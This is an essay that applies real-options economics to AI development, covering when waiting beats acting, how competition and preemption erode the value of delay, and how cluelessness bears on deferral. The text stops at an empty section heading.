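# Expiring options and the cost of waiting under competitive AI development

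## What an option to wait is worth, and what its expiry does to that worth

An option to wait is the ability to postpone an irreversible choice and still make it later. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, economists worked out how to value such options for things like wild land, canals and factories. People who argue about artificial intelligence now use the same reasoning. A company has to decide whether to release a more capable model before it understands how the model behaves. A legislature has to decide whether to regulate before there is much evidence of harm, and governments have to decide whether to bind themselves to limits before they can estimate what they would give up. Waiting lets each of them choose with better knowledge, but in the meantime the choice may vanish, for example because a competitor has released first or the political moment for the law has passed. Expiry is the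 loss of an option before its holder has used it, whatever the cause.

In a simple enough case, we can calculate how likely expiry has to be before it is better to stop waiting. The calculation also shows which few numbers anyone arguing about the AI cases is implicitly guessing at.

### Where the value of waiting comes from

A choice is irreversible if whoever makes it can't undo it, or can undo it only at a heavy loss. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a steel plant. The plant can only make steel, so if demand for steel falls, the owner won't find another steel company willing to pay much for it. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, imagine a government that plans a canal through Everglades National Park. Digging the canal would permanently damage the ecology, but if the government puts off digging, it can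 reconsider next year. Because of this asymmetry, benefits that exceed costs by only a dollar aren't enough to justify digging the canal.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, made the argument about projects with uncertain environmental costs and concluded that good policy would generally restrict them somewhat. Claude Henry published the same idea that year. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later built a general theory of business investment around it in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994).

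*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the logic in a two-period model. An owner can develop a tract of land or preserve it, and developing it in the first period commits the owner to development in the second. At the start of the second period, the owner learns what each use is worth. An owner who has preserved the land can then pick the better use, so the expected payoff is E[max(develop, preserve)]. An owner who must choose the second period's use before learning this can expect only max(E[develop], E[preserve]), the higher of the two uses' expected values. The first payoff is never lower than the second, and it is higher whenever the news could change the decision. The difference is the value of information, which is what it is worth to learn something before choosing rather than after.

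So the option to wait has value only if its holder can learn something by waiting. Fisher states this condition explicitly, and the OECD includes it alongside uncertainty and irreversibility in its account of cost-benefit analysis. It may not hold for anyone who is clueless in the philosophers' sense, with no good grounds to say whether an act's long-run effects are good or bad on balance. The holder must also be able to delay. Weeds (2002), in *Real Options and Game Theory*, treats this second condition as the one that causes trouble in practice, because most investment opportunities have no stated expiry date but competitors can still take them away.

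### The factory

Dixit and Pindyck's standard example is a factory that costs 1,600 to build and then makes one unit a year forever, with no running costs. Each unit sells for 200 now. Next year the price will move to 300 or 100, with equal probability, and stay there. Interest is 10 percent, so a payment due next year is worth 1/1.1 of the same payment today.

If the firm builds now, it expects a price of 200 every year, and that income is worth 2,200 today. Subtracting the cost of the factory leaves a net present value of 600. Under the usual net present value rule, a firm invests whenever expected discounted income exceeds cost, so this firm should build.

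Suppose instead that the firm waits a year. If the price falls to 100, a factory would bring in only 1,100, so the firm doesn't build. If the price rises to 300, a factory would bring in 3,300, leaving the firm 1,700 ahead after it pays 1,600 to build. The chance of that is one half, so the expected gain is 850 a year from now, or about 773 today. Waiting is worth 173 more than building now, even though the firm gives up a year's sales.

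The 173 is the value of what the firm learns minus the cost of the delay. A firm that waited a year and learned nothing would still build, since the average price would still be 200, but its factory would be worth about 545 in today's money, so the delay alone costs 55. What the firm learns is worth about 227 (773 less 545). Economists have called both the 227 and the 173 "option value". Fisher argued that the environmental and business versions of the theory are formally equivalent, but Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes them. The environmental measure is the value of learning given that one preserves, and the Dixit–Pindyck measure is the net value of preserving. Whether to wait depends only on the net figure.

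Waiting can be the worse choice even when the option is certain to remain open. Pindyck works the same example at half the scale, where building a factory for 800 is worth 300 now and 386 after waiting, and then varies the numbers. If the factory costs less than 642, or if the chance of a price rise is above 0.88, the firm should build at once, because the lost year of income outweighs the protection against bad news. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke 1980) had already stated the general principle that committing makes sense only when deferring costs more than the expected value of the information from waiting.

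Pindyck also describes investing as killing the option to wait, and counts the value of that option as a cost of investing. At full scale, the firm that builds now pays 1,600 in cash and gives up an option worth 773, a total of 2,373 for a factory worth 2,200. But if the firm had to build today or never, it would have no option to give up, and the 600 difference between the factory's value and its cash cost would be reason enough to build. Most real cases fall between having a safe option to wait and having none.

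### Letting the option expire

The survival probability, s, is the chance that the option is still open when the waiting ends. Assume for now that a firm that loses the option gets nothing. Waiting is then worth 773 × s, and building now is better if s is below 600/773, or about 0.78. A chance of about 22 percent of losing the option during the year therefore cancels the advantage of waiting.

The value of an option to wait depends heavily on how long the wait lasts, and the hazard rate lets us account for this. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event, here the option's expiry, happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate is constant at h a year, the option survives t years with probability e^(−ht). At 25 percent a year, it survives one year with probability 0.78, two years with probability 0.61 and three with probability 0.47.

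Now change the factory example so that the price stays at 200 for longer before it moves. The value of building today remains 600, and the rest changes fast:

| Years until the firm learns the price | Value of waiting if the option is safe | Survival probability needed to break even | Constant hazard rate at which waiting breaks even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 773 | 0.78 | 25% a year |
| 2 | 702 | 0.85 | 8% a year |
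| 3 | 639 | 0.94 | 2% a year |

If the wait is four years, the firm should build now even if nothing threatens the option. Slow learning makes waiting less valuable because it delays the payoff and leaves more time in which the option could be lost. Anyone who argues for waiting should therefore estimate how quickly the relevant knowledge will arrive, as well as how great the danger is.

News often arrives gradually rather than on a fixed date. McDonald and Siegel model this by letting a project's value vary at random, and they calculate how far it must rise above the project's cost before a firm should commit. With no upward or downward trend, an interest rate of 2 percent and a variance of 0.02 a year in the project's growth, the firm should wait until benefits are twice the cost. They then let the project's value drop to zero at some unpredictable moment, which is equivalent to giving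 the option an unknown expiry date. The hazard rate, which measures how likely this drop is in a given year, is added to the discount rate. A hazard of 3 percent a year therefore has the same effect as raising interest from 2 to 5 percent, and the required ratio of benefits to costs falls from 2.00 to 1.56. Putting larger hazards into their formula gives 1.33 at 10 percent a year and 1.19 at 30 percent. The risk of expiry weakens the case for waiting, quickly at first, but even at a high hazard the firm should wait until benefits exceed costs by some margin.

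This result relies on McDonald and Siegel's explicit assumption that expiry is unrelated to changes in the project's value. But rivals usually enter when the market looks good. The holder's decision therefore depends on the probability that the option survives when they would want to use it. In the factory example, the firm would use its option only if the price rose. If a competitor would enter only after a price rise, the overall survival probability needed to justify waiting goes up from 0.78 to 0.89. If a competitor would enter only after a price fall, the firm can ignore it.

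### When losing the option is not neutral

So far we have assumed that a firm that loses its option gets nothing. Suppose it instead loses 400, perhaps because a rival's factory damages its existing business. Waiting is then worth 773 × s − 400 × (1 − s), and the break-even survival probability rises from 0.78 to about 0.85.

The general rule is to compare

*the value of acting now*

with

*s × the value of choosing later + (1 − s) × the value of the world in which the option was lost.*

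If acting now is worth less than an informed later choice and more than the lost world, waiting breaks even at

*s = (now − lost) / (later − lost).*

The lost world may be bad, neutral or good, though people tend to leave it out of the calculation or assume it is a disaster. If losing the option cost the firm 5,000, it would need a 97 percent chance of survival before waiting made sense. If losing the option left the firm 200 better off, a 70 percent chance would be enough. If the lost world were worth 600 or more, the firm should wait however likely expiry was. This last case is plausible. Weeds discusses markets in which the second mover does better than the first, for instance because the first firm to enter finds out at its own expense whether there is demand.

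A bad lost world is a reason to act now only to the extent that acting now prevents it. If the rival would arrive with the same probability and do the same 400 of damage whether or not the firm had built its factory, the damage appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels, so the threshold goes back to 0.78. People who argue that "if we wait, something terrible may happen" often skip this step. They need to explain why the terrible thing becomes less likely if "we" go first.

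An oil lease lapses on a known date whatever its holder does, so s is nearly independent of the holder's actions. But the date on which a rival moves is unknown, as Weeds stresses, and may depend on what the waiting firm does. In *Strategic investment under uncertainty*, Chevalier-Roignant, Flath and colleagues (2010) review models that treat competition as an outside force, either a steady cost of waiting or a sudden random loss. Both kinds of model favour earlier investment, but neither explains why competitors enter when they do, so they consider a game-theoretic treatment more appropriate.

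A holder who can influence s can also pay to keep the option alive. At a survival probability of 0.7, a firm would do best to build now, which is worth 600. If the option were guaranteed to still be there next year, it would be worth 773, so the firm should pay up to 173 for that guarantee. At a survival probability of 0.9, the firm would wait anyway, and the guarantee is worth only about 77. The holder can also pay to learn faster. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models companies deciding when to adopt AI. In the model, a firm runs a small pilot to learn about its own organisation while the larger commitment stays open.

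The same work repeats a warning from the management literature that not every postponed decision is a real option. The holder needs a credible right to act later, a limit on how much it can lose while waiting, and a later point at which it will decide. A company that says "we'll look at this again next year" without any of these has only postponed the decision.

### How options end in AI development

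An option to wait can expire in at least four ways in AI development:

- A rival acts first: another company or state deploys the kind of system that the waiting party was still studying, and the fear of this can push each side into preemption, which means acting early so that a rival does not.
- A governance window closes: a rule or agreement that lawmakers or states could have made in one period becomes impossible or much more expensive, perhaps because the parties now know who stands to lose by it.
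- Powerful AI arrives before the research is done: the safety work was worth waiting for, but the systems it was meant to make safe are already running.
- The waiting party loses its influence: a developer that holds back falls behind, and by the time it knows what ought to happen it can no longer do much about it.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, contains versions of two of these. They argue that anyone who waits for certainty about explosive AI progress will be too late to prepare, and that some arrangements are possible only while nobody knows who will hold power afterwards. But they also argue that, for much of the preparation, little is lost if it turns out to be unnecessary. Where that is true, waiting has hardly any option value, and the survival probability barely matters. The hard cases are those where acting early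 is expensive or impossible to undo.

Loss of influence is the route that AI developers have the most obvious interest in stressing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, clearly describes a bad lost world in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). According to the policy, if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The July 2026 version adds that this has not yet happened, so the description is a forecast. The size of the loss also depends on whose losses are counted. If an equally careful competitor takes the lead, the company that waited may have lost a great deal of money and the public almost nothing.

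## Deferral as an answer to cluelessness, and the premise that the option survives

The factory owner at least knows that a price of 300 is good news and a price of 100 is bad. Many people who face choices about AI are clueless about whether the act they are considering would help or harm in the long run. One natural answer to cluelessness is to leave the decision to better-informed people later, which assumes that they will still be able to make it.

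### What it means to be clueless

*Cluelessness* (Greaves 2016) starts from the fact that nobody can predict most of the consequences of any act. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds. That changes which children some of them conceive, and everything those children do is partly a consequence of the help. These effects don't fade over time, and they don't reliably cancel out. If an act has n independent effects, each as likely to be good as bad, the typical size of their sum grows with the square root of n. So the distant effects almost certainly outweigh the benefit to the old lady, but nobody knows whether they are good or bad overall.

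Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and doesn't think it should trouble anyone. For every story in which helping leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping does. A sensible person gives the two stories equal probability, so they cancel out, and the difference in expected value depends only on the visible benefit.

Complex cluelessness is harder to dismiss. It arises when a person has some reasons to think that one act's long-run effects would be systematically better, some reasons to think that the other's would be, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical,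 so there is no special reason to assign equal probabilities to the two conclusions. She finds the same structure in government decisions about war and taxes. A law that slows AI developers in one country plausibly has this structure too, since it might give safety researchers more time but might also let a less careful developer abroad take the lead.

One response is to settle on a probability anyway. Greaves explores an alternative in which a clueless person holds a set of probability functions, because the evidence doesn't favour any one of them. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, combines this with a decision rule called maximality, under which a person prefers one act to another only if it has the higher expected value on every function in the set. He applies it to a choice between the Against Malaria Foundation, which by the estimate he cites saves a young child's life for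 about $4,500, and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 to grant a sick child's wish. A minute change in the probability of human extinction would outweigh the difference between a life and a wish, and the evidence doesn't show which donation would raise that probability. Mogensen thinks that at least one reasonable probability function therefore favours Make-A-Wish, in which case a donor who follows the rule need not prefer the Against Malaria Foundation. He doubts that projects aimed directly at the far future do better, because there is so little evidence that they work.

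### The argument for deferring

Neither Greaves nor Mogensen concludes that a clueless person should wait. William MacAskill made the link in a 2019 essay, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, where he suggested that people today may be so bad at predicting consequences, or so unsure of the right values, that they would do better to save their resources for later altruists who know more. The argument has roughly these steps:

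1. The agent has no good grounds to say whether acting now would do more good than harm.
2. People who choose later will know more about this than the agent does.
3. The agent can leave the choice to them at little cost, by saving money and avoiding irreversible steps.
4. The choice will still be open when they come to make it, and they will have the power to make it.
5. They will choose reasonably well, given what they know.
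6. So the agent should defer.

The economist Philip Trammell defends a financial version of deferral called patient philanthropy, the view that donors should often invest for decades or even centuries before they give. In an interview with Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), *How becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good*, he points out that money earning 7 percent a year roughly doubles every decade, so it grows about a thousandfold in a century. He also expects later donors to know more, since fields such as development economics are only a few decades old and have already changed their methods several times. Patient donors can also buy long-term assets cheaply. A hundred-year lease costs about 90 percent of the price of owning land outright, so somebody who cares only about what happens after the lease can buy that part for about 10 percent. Patient philanthropy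 need not leave the present unfunded. In the simplest cases Trammell models in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2021), impatient donors pay for the early years and patient donors for the later ones.

Longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, have made a similar argument about humanity as a whole. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* sets out the argument before criticising it: if people don't know whether humanity's future will be good, they should keep civilisation going and learn more, because they could still choose to end it later, whereas extinction can't be undone.

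Both versions need the fourth premise, that the option survives. A donor's savings may be stolen, confiscated by a government, or left to trustees who care about something else. Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, adds that a foundation may cease to exist before it acts. The expiry objection is that deferring hands the choice to wiser people only with probability s, the probability that the option survives. Otherwise, whoever or whatever closed the option determines the outcome.

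MacAskill (2022) describes two worldviews on which the present is the time to act. On the "Time of Perils" view, the risk of catastrophe is unusually high now, and on the "Value Lock-in" view, somebody may soon fix the world's values permanently. He rejects the claim that we live at such a hinge of history, partly because its prior probability is so low and partly because people's ability to influence the future has been rising and should keep rising. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper gives the example of a rich, educated altruist in 1600, who would not have known about most of the existential risks of the time, such as asteroids, and could have done little about them.

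But that altruist's ignorance supports the second premise, not the fourth. It suggests that people in 2026 could use the money better, but leaves open whether a fund set up in 1600 would have reached them. Trammell acknowledges that invested assets can be stolen or drift from their purpose. For that reason, he told Wiblin and colleagues, spending now could be right if this century were the most important of the next ten or so, even if it weren't the most important ever. He isn't convinced of that either.

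### How much expiry matters to someone who is clueless

Suppose an act is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and waiting reveals which. The only downside of waiting is the risk of losing the option, and a lost option is worth 0.

Acting now is worth 10p − 10(1 − p), which is 20p − 10. An agent who waits will act only if the news is good and the option is still open, so waiting is worth 10ps. Waiting is better whenever

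*s > 2 − 1/p.*

Equivalently, waiting is better as long as the chance of losing the option is smaller than (1 − p)/p, the odds that the act is bad. At p = 0.9 those odds are one to nine, so acting now is better once the chance of expiry exceeds about 11 percent. At p = 0.5 the odds are even, so waiting is better unless the option is certain to expire.

| Probability that the act is good | Survival probability needed if a lost option is worth 0 | Survival probability needed if a lost option is worth −5 and acting now prevents the loss |
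| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | anything above 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

If a lost option is worth nothing, expiry matters least to the people who are most clueless about whether the act would do good or harm. At p = 0.5, acting now is worth 0 on average, while waiting is worth 0.05 even if the option has only a 1 percent chance of surviving. A developer who is 90 percent sure that a release would do good has reason to worry about being too late, but one who has no idea can't use the risk of expiry as a reason to release.

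This depends on gains and losses being the same size. If the act were worth +20 or −10, an agent at p = 0.5 would expect to gain 5 by acting now, and waiting would be better only if the option's survival probability were above 0.5. The clueless agent is protected because the expected value of acting is close to zero, and a probability of one half ensures this only when the possible gain and loss are equal.

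The third column of the table is less favorable to deferral, because an agent who loses the option suffers a loss of 5 that acting now would have prevented. Waiting is then worth 10ps − 5(1 − s), which is better than acting now only if s exceeds (4p − 1)/(2p + 1). At p = 0.5, the option must now be more likely than not to survive for waiting to be better. As with the factory, the loss counts only if acting would prevent it. Otherwise the second column applies.

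Anyone who relies on the third column while claiming to be clueless says they can't tell whether their own act would do good, yet is confident that the world in which they lost the option would be bad. If that world is equally likely to be worth +5 or −5, its expected value is 0 and the second column applies. The two claims can be consistent, since a person may have no idea whether a particular treaty would help and still know that nuclear war would be terrible. But a developer who is unsure whether its own release would do good and certain that a rival's would do harm needs a reason why the considerations that leave it clueless about its own don't also apply to the rival's.

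### When p is a range

An agent who takes Greaves's imprecise probabilities seriously may refuse to name a single p. Suppose every value from 0.1 to 0.9 seems reasonable to them, s is 0.5, and a lost option is again worth 0. At p = 0.1, acting now is worth −8 and waiting is worth 0.5. At p = 0.9, acting now is worth 8 and waiting is worth 4.5. Neither option is better at every p, so under Mogensen's maximality rule the agent may choose either.

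For waiting to be the only permissible choice, it must beat acting now even at the top of the range, which here requires s above 0.89. If the range ran only from 0.4 to 0.6, s above 0.33 would be enough. An agent with a precise p of 0.5 should wait however unlikely the option is to survive, but an agent with the wide range can't be sure that waiting is better unless the option is very likely to survive. Expiry therefore makes deferral permissible rather than required. It doesn't oblige the agent to act, because acting now still looks bad at the bottom of the range.

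If acting would prevent a loss of 5, expiry can make acting better than waiting at every p. When p ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, this happens if s is below 0.33. Waiting is better at every p if s is above 0.64, and between those two values of s the agent may do either.

A more cautious rule compares only the worst expected value of each choice. On the range from 0.1 to 0.9, it favours waiting at any positive s, even in the version with the loss of 5, because the expected value of acting could be as low as −8, while that of waiting is never below −5. Mogensen considers this rule too restrictive, since it makes people behave as though the most pessimistic estimate were correct. He doesn't insist that maximality is correct either, only that nobody can yet rule it out. I don't see how to say what chance of survival the option needs, for a deeply clueless agent, without first choosing between such rules.

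### Urgency does not say which way to act

Defenders of waiting can reply that knowing a window will close doesn't show what one should do before then. The opportunity to benefit from saving may also close. Trammell suggested to Wiblin and colleagues that interest rates are high today because most people are impatient, and that patient investors will eventually own so much of the world's wealth that the opportunity disappears. Wiblin objected that this window has apparently been open for 5,000 years. Trammell answered that property rights may only now be secure enough for anyone to use it, though he called this possible but not likely. *Patient vs urgent longtermism has little direct bearing on giving now vs later* also separates urgency from the decision to spend. It tentatively recommends that both patient and urgent longtermists spend at current margins and, if anything, finds the case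 for saving slightly stronger for urgent longtermists.

The reply works in the top row of the table when a lost option is worth nothing, because someone with no idea which way to act gains nothing by acting early. It fails when the outcome after losing the option is bad and a particular act would prevent it, because the urgency then favours that act.

### Using an option up and prolonging it

So far the agent could only act or wait, but some acts keep the choice open for longer. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses the option of keeping them private, because it can't recall the copies. A legislature that gives a regulator the power to halt a release can still decide next year whether to halt it. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* makes the equivalent point about donors. It lists extinction, expropriation, value drift and changing opportunities as reasons to discount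 the future, and notes that people can lower the discount rate.

Prolonging the option helps most when the agent can't rank acting against waiting, as with the agent whose p ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, with s at 0.5 and a lost option worth 0. Suppose this agent can give up an amount c of value to make the option certain to survive. Prolonging is then worth 10p − c. It beats plain waiting at every p in the range if c is below 0.5, and it beats acting now at every p in the range if c is below 1. So if c is below 0.5, the maximality rule no longer permits either plain waiting or acting now.

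But prolonging the option is also an act with long-run effects, and Greaves's three conditions may hold for it as they do for bednets. A clause that makes a charitable trust harder to raid probably does little except protect the trust. A worldwide halt to AI training would keep many choices open, but it would also delay medical benefits and change which companies and states hold power, and someone could be clueless about the net effect. The calculation above treats the whole cost of prolonging as a known number, so it is a fair guide only when the act's main effect is to keep the later choice available.

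### When nobody knows the rate of expiry

Trammell also replies that uncertainty about the expiry rate favours waiting. If savings might face either a high or a low rate of expropriation, most of their expected value comes from the case where the rate is low.

The arithmetic supports him over long periods. At a steady hazard rate of 10 percent a year, an option has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting a century. If the rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 19 percent, the average is still 10 percent, but the chance of lasting a century is about 18 percent. Over three years, the same uncertainty about the rate raises the chance of survival only from 74 to 77 percent. Decisions about releasing a model or passing a law usually involve waits of a few years, so the reply makes very little difference to them, though it matters a great deal for a centuries-old foundation.

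It also compares cases with the same average rate, and people who are unsure of the rate may have the average wrong. Wiblin mentioned research suggesting that estimates of investment returns are too high because they leave out the Russian, German and Argentinian stock markets, many of which went to zero at some point. Lempel raised the separate problem that money may do less good in the worlds where savings survive and grow, because there will be so much of it. Trammell agreed and said his model included diminishing returns.

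### Successors who can't choose, or choose badly

The main point of *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* is that an option may still exist in principle when nobody is able or willing to use it. The option to end civilisation would be valuable in futures that have gone terribly wrong, but people in those futures are least likely to have the power, motivation or coordination to use it. If they had all three, the future would probably not have gone so wrong. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, likewise expect most of the future's potential harm to come from worlds controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, including misaligned AI.

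Suppose one future in ten goes badly, and the power to stop survives in all nine of the others but not in that one. The option then survives 90 percent of the time but is worth nothing, because it is missing in the only future where it is needed. This is a much worse form of the problem of the rival who enters only when prices rise. In the ±10 example, the relevant probability is the chance that the option survives, with somebody able to use it, in the cases where the act turns out to be good.

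Successors who merely make mistakes are less of a threat to the argument. Suppose they judge the act correctly 80 percent of the time, whether it is good or bad. For a clueless agent at p = 0.5, leaving the choice to them is worth 3 if the option survives, compared with 5 for perfect successors and 0 for acting now. Deferring is still better than acting now at any positive s, and this holds for any successors who do better than chance. For an agent at p = 0.9, deferring is worth at most 7, compared with 8 for acting now, so that agent shouldn't defer even if the option is certain to survive.

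Successors with bad values might do worse than chance. One commenter on the post argued that option value is most convincing when the person who keeps the option will also use it, and that humanity as a whole might choose the opposite of what he would. This objection is more serious for the longtermist argument than for patient philanthropy, because a donor can choose trustees carefully, while humanity can't choose its descendants in that way.

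The post concludes that some resources should go to making the future better if humanity survives, instead of relying on later people to fix it. It doesn't recommend letting extinction happen. Lukas Gloor, a researcher it quotes at length, still thinks option value makes reducing extinction risk considerably more important, though not overwhelmingly so. Another commenter complained that the title suggests the argument covers keeping options open in general, when it concerns only extinction. That seems right, since a two-year delay in releasing a model leaves the decision with much the same people, and whether they will still have any power over it depends on what happens in those two years.

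### Many actors who each judge alone

The last reply is the unilateralist's curse, which Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named in a 2016 paper. It arises when any one of several well-meaning actors can bring about the same outcome alone, and each makes an imperfect estimate of its value. The most optimistic actor then decides for everyone, and that actor's estimate is likely to be too high. If the outcome is harmful and each of five actors has an independent 20 percent chance of mistaking it for a good one, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 67 percent. With ten actors it is 89 percent. Fear that the option will expire makes this worse, because it gives each actor a reason not to wait for the others' opinions.

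Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that actors in this position move towards conformity, for instance by talking to one another first or by taking into account that others have held back. The ±10 example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an actor starts at p = 0.5 and then judges the act beneficial, using an assessment that is right 80 percent of the time. Its p rises to 0.8, and it should wait only if s is above 0.75. If it then learns that an equally reliable and independent colleague judged the same act harmful, p returns to 0.5, and it should wait at any positive s.

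But the curse also makes options expire. If each of ten developers has an independent 5 percent chance of going ahead in a given year, the chance that all of them wait is about 60 percent. If one commits to waiting, that chance rises only to 63 percent. A single careful developer can avoid making the mistake itself, but it can do little alone to keep the option open for everyone.

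## Models in which a rival may deploy first

The ten developers in the last example each had a fixed 5 percent chance of going ahead. Real rivals watch one another, and each one's timing depends on when it expects the others to move. Economists call this a preemption game. The survival probability then depends on the rival's decision, which depends on what the rival expects the waiting party to do.

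### How rivals use up the value of waiting

Suppose two firms can each launch the same product, and whoever launches second gets nothing. In today's money, launching first is worth 0 in year 1, 20 in year 2, 40 in year 3, 60 in year 4 and 80 in year 5, after which the value stops growing. A firm with no competitor would wait until year 5. But if a firm expects its rival to launch in year 5, it can launch in year 4 and get 60 instead of nothing. The rival anticipates this and prefers year 3, so the first firm prefers year 2. The undercutting stops in year 1, when launching first is worth no more than launching second. The firms have lost the whole 80, although neither received any bad news about the product. If launching second were worth 20, the undercutting would stop in year 2.

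Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, showed that the threat of preemption equalises the payoffs of two competing firms in this way, though the result doesn't generally extend to more than two firms. They also found an exception when the gain from moving first is small enough. Both firms can then wait and adopt late in equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing its own plan alone.

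Grenadier (2002) found that competition between firms "drastically erodes" the value of the option to wait, so that firms invest when the net present value is barely above zero. Competition reduces that value more than random expiry does in McDonald and Siegel's model, where a firm has some reason to wait for a margin above zero even when the hazard rate is high.

### When rivals hold back together

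Competition can also make firms wait longer. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds 2000, final version 2002) models two firms competing for a patent whose value fluctuates randomly. A firm that pays the fixed cost of starting research has a constant chance per year of making the discovery, so a firm that starts second can still win.

In this model, the firm that starts first has a period in which only it can make the discovery, which encourages preemption. But starting also makes the other firm's option to wait less valuable, because the leader may now win the patent at any moment, so the other firm joins sooner. A firm that expects this reaction may prefer not to start the race. Weeds compares the firms to long-distance runners who stay in a pack for most of the course because nobody wants to set off the sprint.

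The uncertainty of the prize largely determines which effect dominates. The following figures assume an interest rate of 5 percent, a 10 percent yearly hazard rate of discovery and a patent value with no trend. If the patent's value has a volatility of 20 percent a year, Weeds's formulas imply that a lone firm should start research when the patent is worth 2.8 times the research cost, but that when there are two rivals, one of them starts at 1.7 times. At a volatility of 50 percent, the formulas imply that a lone firm should wait until the patent is worth 6.4 times the cost, and that two rivals can both wait until it is worth 10.7 times.

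Even at 50 percent, the early race remains a possible equilibrium. Each firm may start early only because it fears the other will, which Weeds calls "attack as a means of defence". She expects firms to settle on the later date because it leaves both better off, but each must trust the other to reason the same way.

In Weeds's model, firms competing for a prize of uncertain value both delay investing because the second to invest can still win. As the hazard rate of discovery rises, the first to invest becomes almost certain to win, and joint delay gives way to preemption. In the limit, the leader invests as soon as it would break even. The very uncertain value of advanced AI seems to favour mutual delay too, but Weeds's result carries over only if the first developer to deploy could still lose to a rival.

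### Cutting research short

Weeds's firms learn the patent's value by watching it, but AI developers have to do research to find out whether a system is safe, and a rival may launch in the meantime. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (Bai, 2022) models two players who can pay for information about whether a risky launch will succeed. Conclusive good or bad news arrives at random. Bad news tends to arrive faster, so hearing nothing makes a player more optimistic. Neither player can see what the other has learned or whether it has launched.

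A player with no rival would do research until it was confident enough, then launch. But if a player's launch time were predictable, its rival could launch just before it. So in the equilibria with research, both players do research for a while and then, if they have heard nothing, launch at a random time.

Under competition, a player may skip research into whether a launch will succeed, even when that research is free. In Bai's illustrative payoffs, a successful launch gives 1 to the player who launches first, 0.3 to the one who launches second, and 0.5 to each if they launch together. If the launch fails, the payoffs are −1, −1.7 and −1.5. Suppose the rival is about to launch without research. A player who thinks success has probability p can expect 0.5p − 1.5(1 − p) from launching at the same time, or 0.3p from doing the research and launching second only if it shows the launch will succeed.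 Launching without research is better if p is above about 0.88, and each player's doing so then gives the other a reason to do the same. Bai puts the cutoff at 0.75, where launching together without research breaks even. But if research is free, a player with p = 0.8 would do better to keep learning until certain.

Bai also considers fiercer competition, in which coming second with a successful product is worse than never launching. In one equilibrium, a player who has had no good news by a certain time gives up research, because the rival has probably launched already. If coming second means a loss of 0.5 and good news arrives at a rate of 0.6 a year, that time limit is about 1.8 years, however optimistic the players were at the start. Adding rivals shrinks the range of beliefs at which players do research, unless the advantage of being first shrinks too.

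### A race in which everyone shares the disaster

In these models, a player can avoid the harm from a bad project by staying out of it, but staying out gives no protection from a disaster that harms everyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this danger with competing AI teams that choose how much safety to give up for speed.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, applies the theory of preemption to a race between two states for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. Research before deployment makes the system safer. After τ years, the probability that it does what its developer intends is

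*π = 1 − e^(−λτ),*

where λ is the speed of safety learning. If λ is 0.2 a year, π reaches 0.8 after about eight years, and one more year raises it to 0.84.

The first state to deploy pays a cost I. If the system is safe, its value V goes mostly to this leader, while the follower gets a share S. If it isn't safe, each state loses D. The expected payoffs are

*leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I*

*follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.*

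A state prefers leading to following when the first payoff exceeds the second. The disaster term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both, so it drops out. What remains is that leading is better when V is above

*I / ((1 − 2S)π),*

which Tan calls the preemption threshold. He compares it with the value at which deploying is worth more than nothing to the leader, the survival threshold:

*(I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π).*

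Between the two is what Tan calls the "suicide region", where a state deploys although it expects to lose by doing so. With I = 1, S = 0 and π = 0.8, the thresholds are:

| Loss to each state in a disaster (D) | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold | Threshold counting both states' losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 1.25 | 6.25 | 11.25 |
| 50 | 1.25 | 13.75 | 26.25 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 26.25 | 51.25 |

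The last column shows the value at which a planner who cared about both states would deploy. Making the disaster five times worse changes this threshold and the survival threshold substantially but leaves the preemption threshold unchanged. Tan concludes that a greater shared danger doesn't deter the race and widens the range in which rational states deploy at an expected loss.

For example, suppose V is 3 and D is 20. Leading is worth 2.4 − 4 − 1 = −2.6 and following is worth −4, so leading is better by 1.4. If D is 100, the payoffs are −18.6 and −20, and leading is still better by 1.4.

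The preemption threshold depends on the probability of disaster, though not its size, because an unsafe system brings its owner no prize. If π were 0.5 instead of 0.8, the threshold would be 2 instead of 1.25. Tan argues that "warning shots", smaller AI disasters that many people expect to make states more careful, would change little unless they led to new rules, because they mainly raise estimates of D. But an accident could also convince a state that its own system is less likely to work as intended, and in his model that would make it wait for a larger prize.

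### The developer that thinks it is safer

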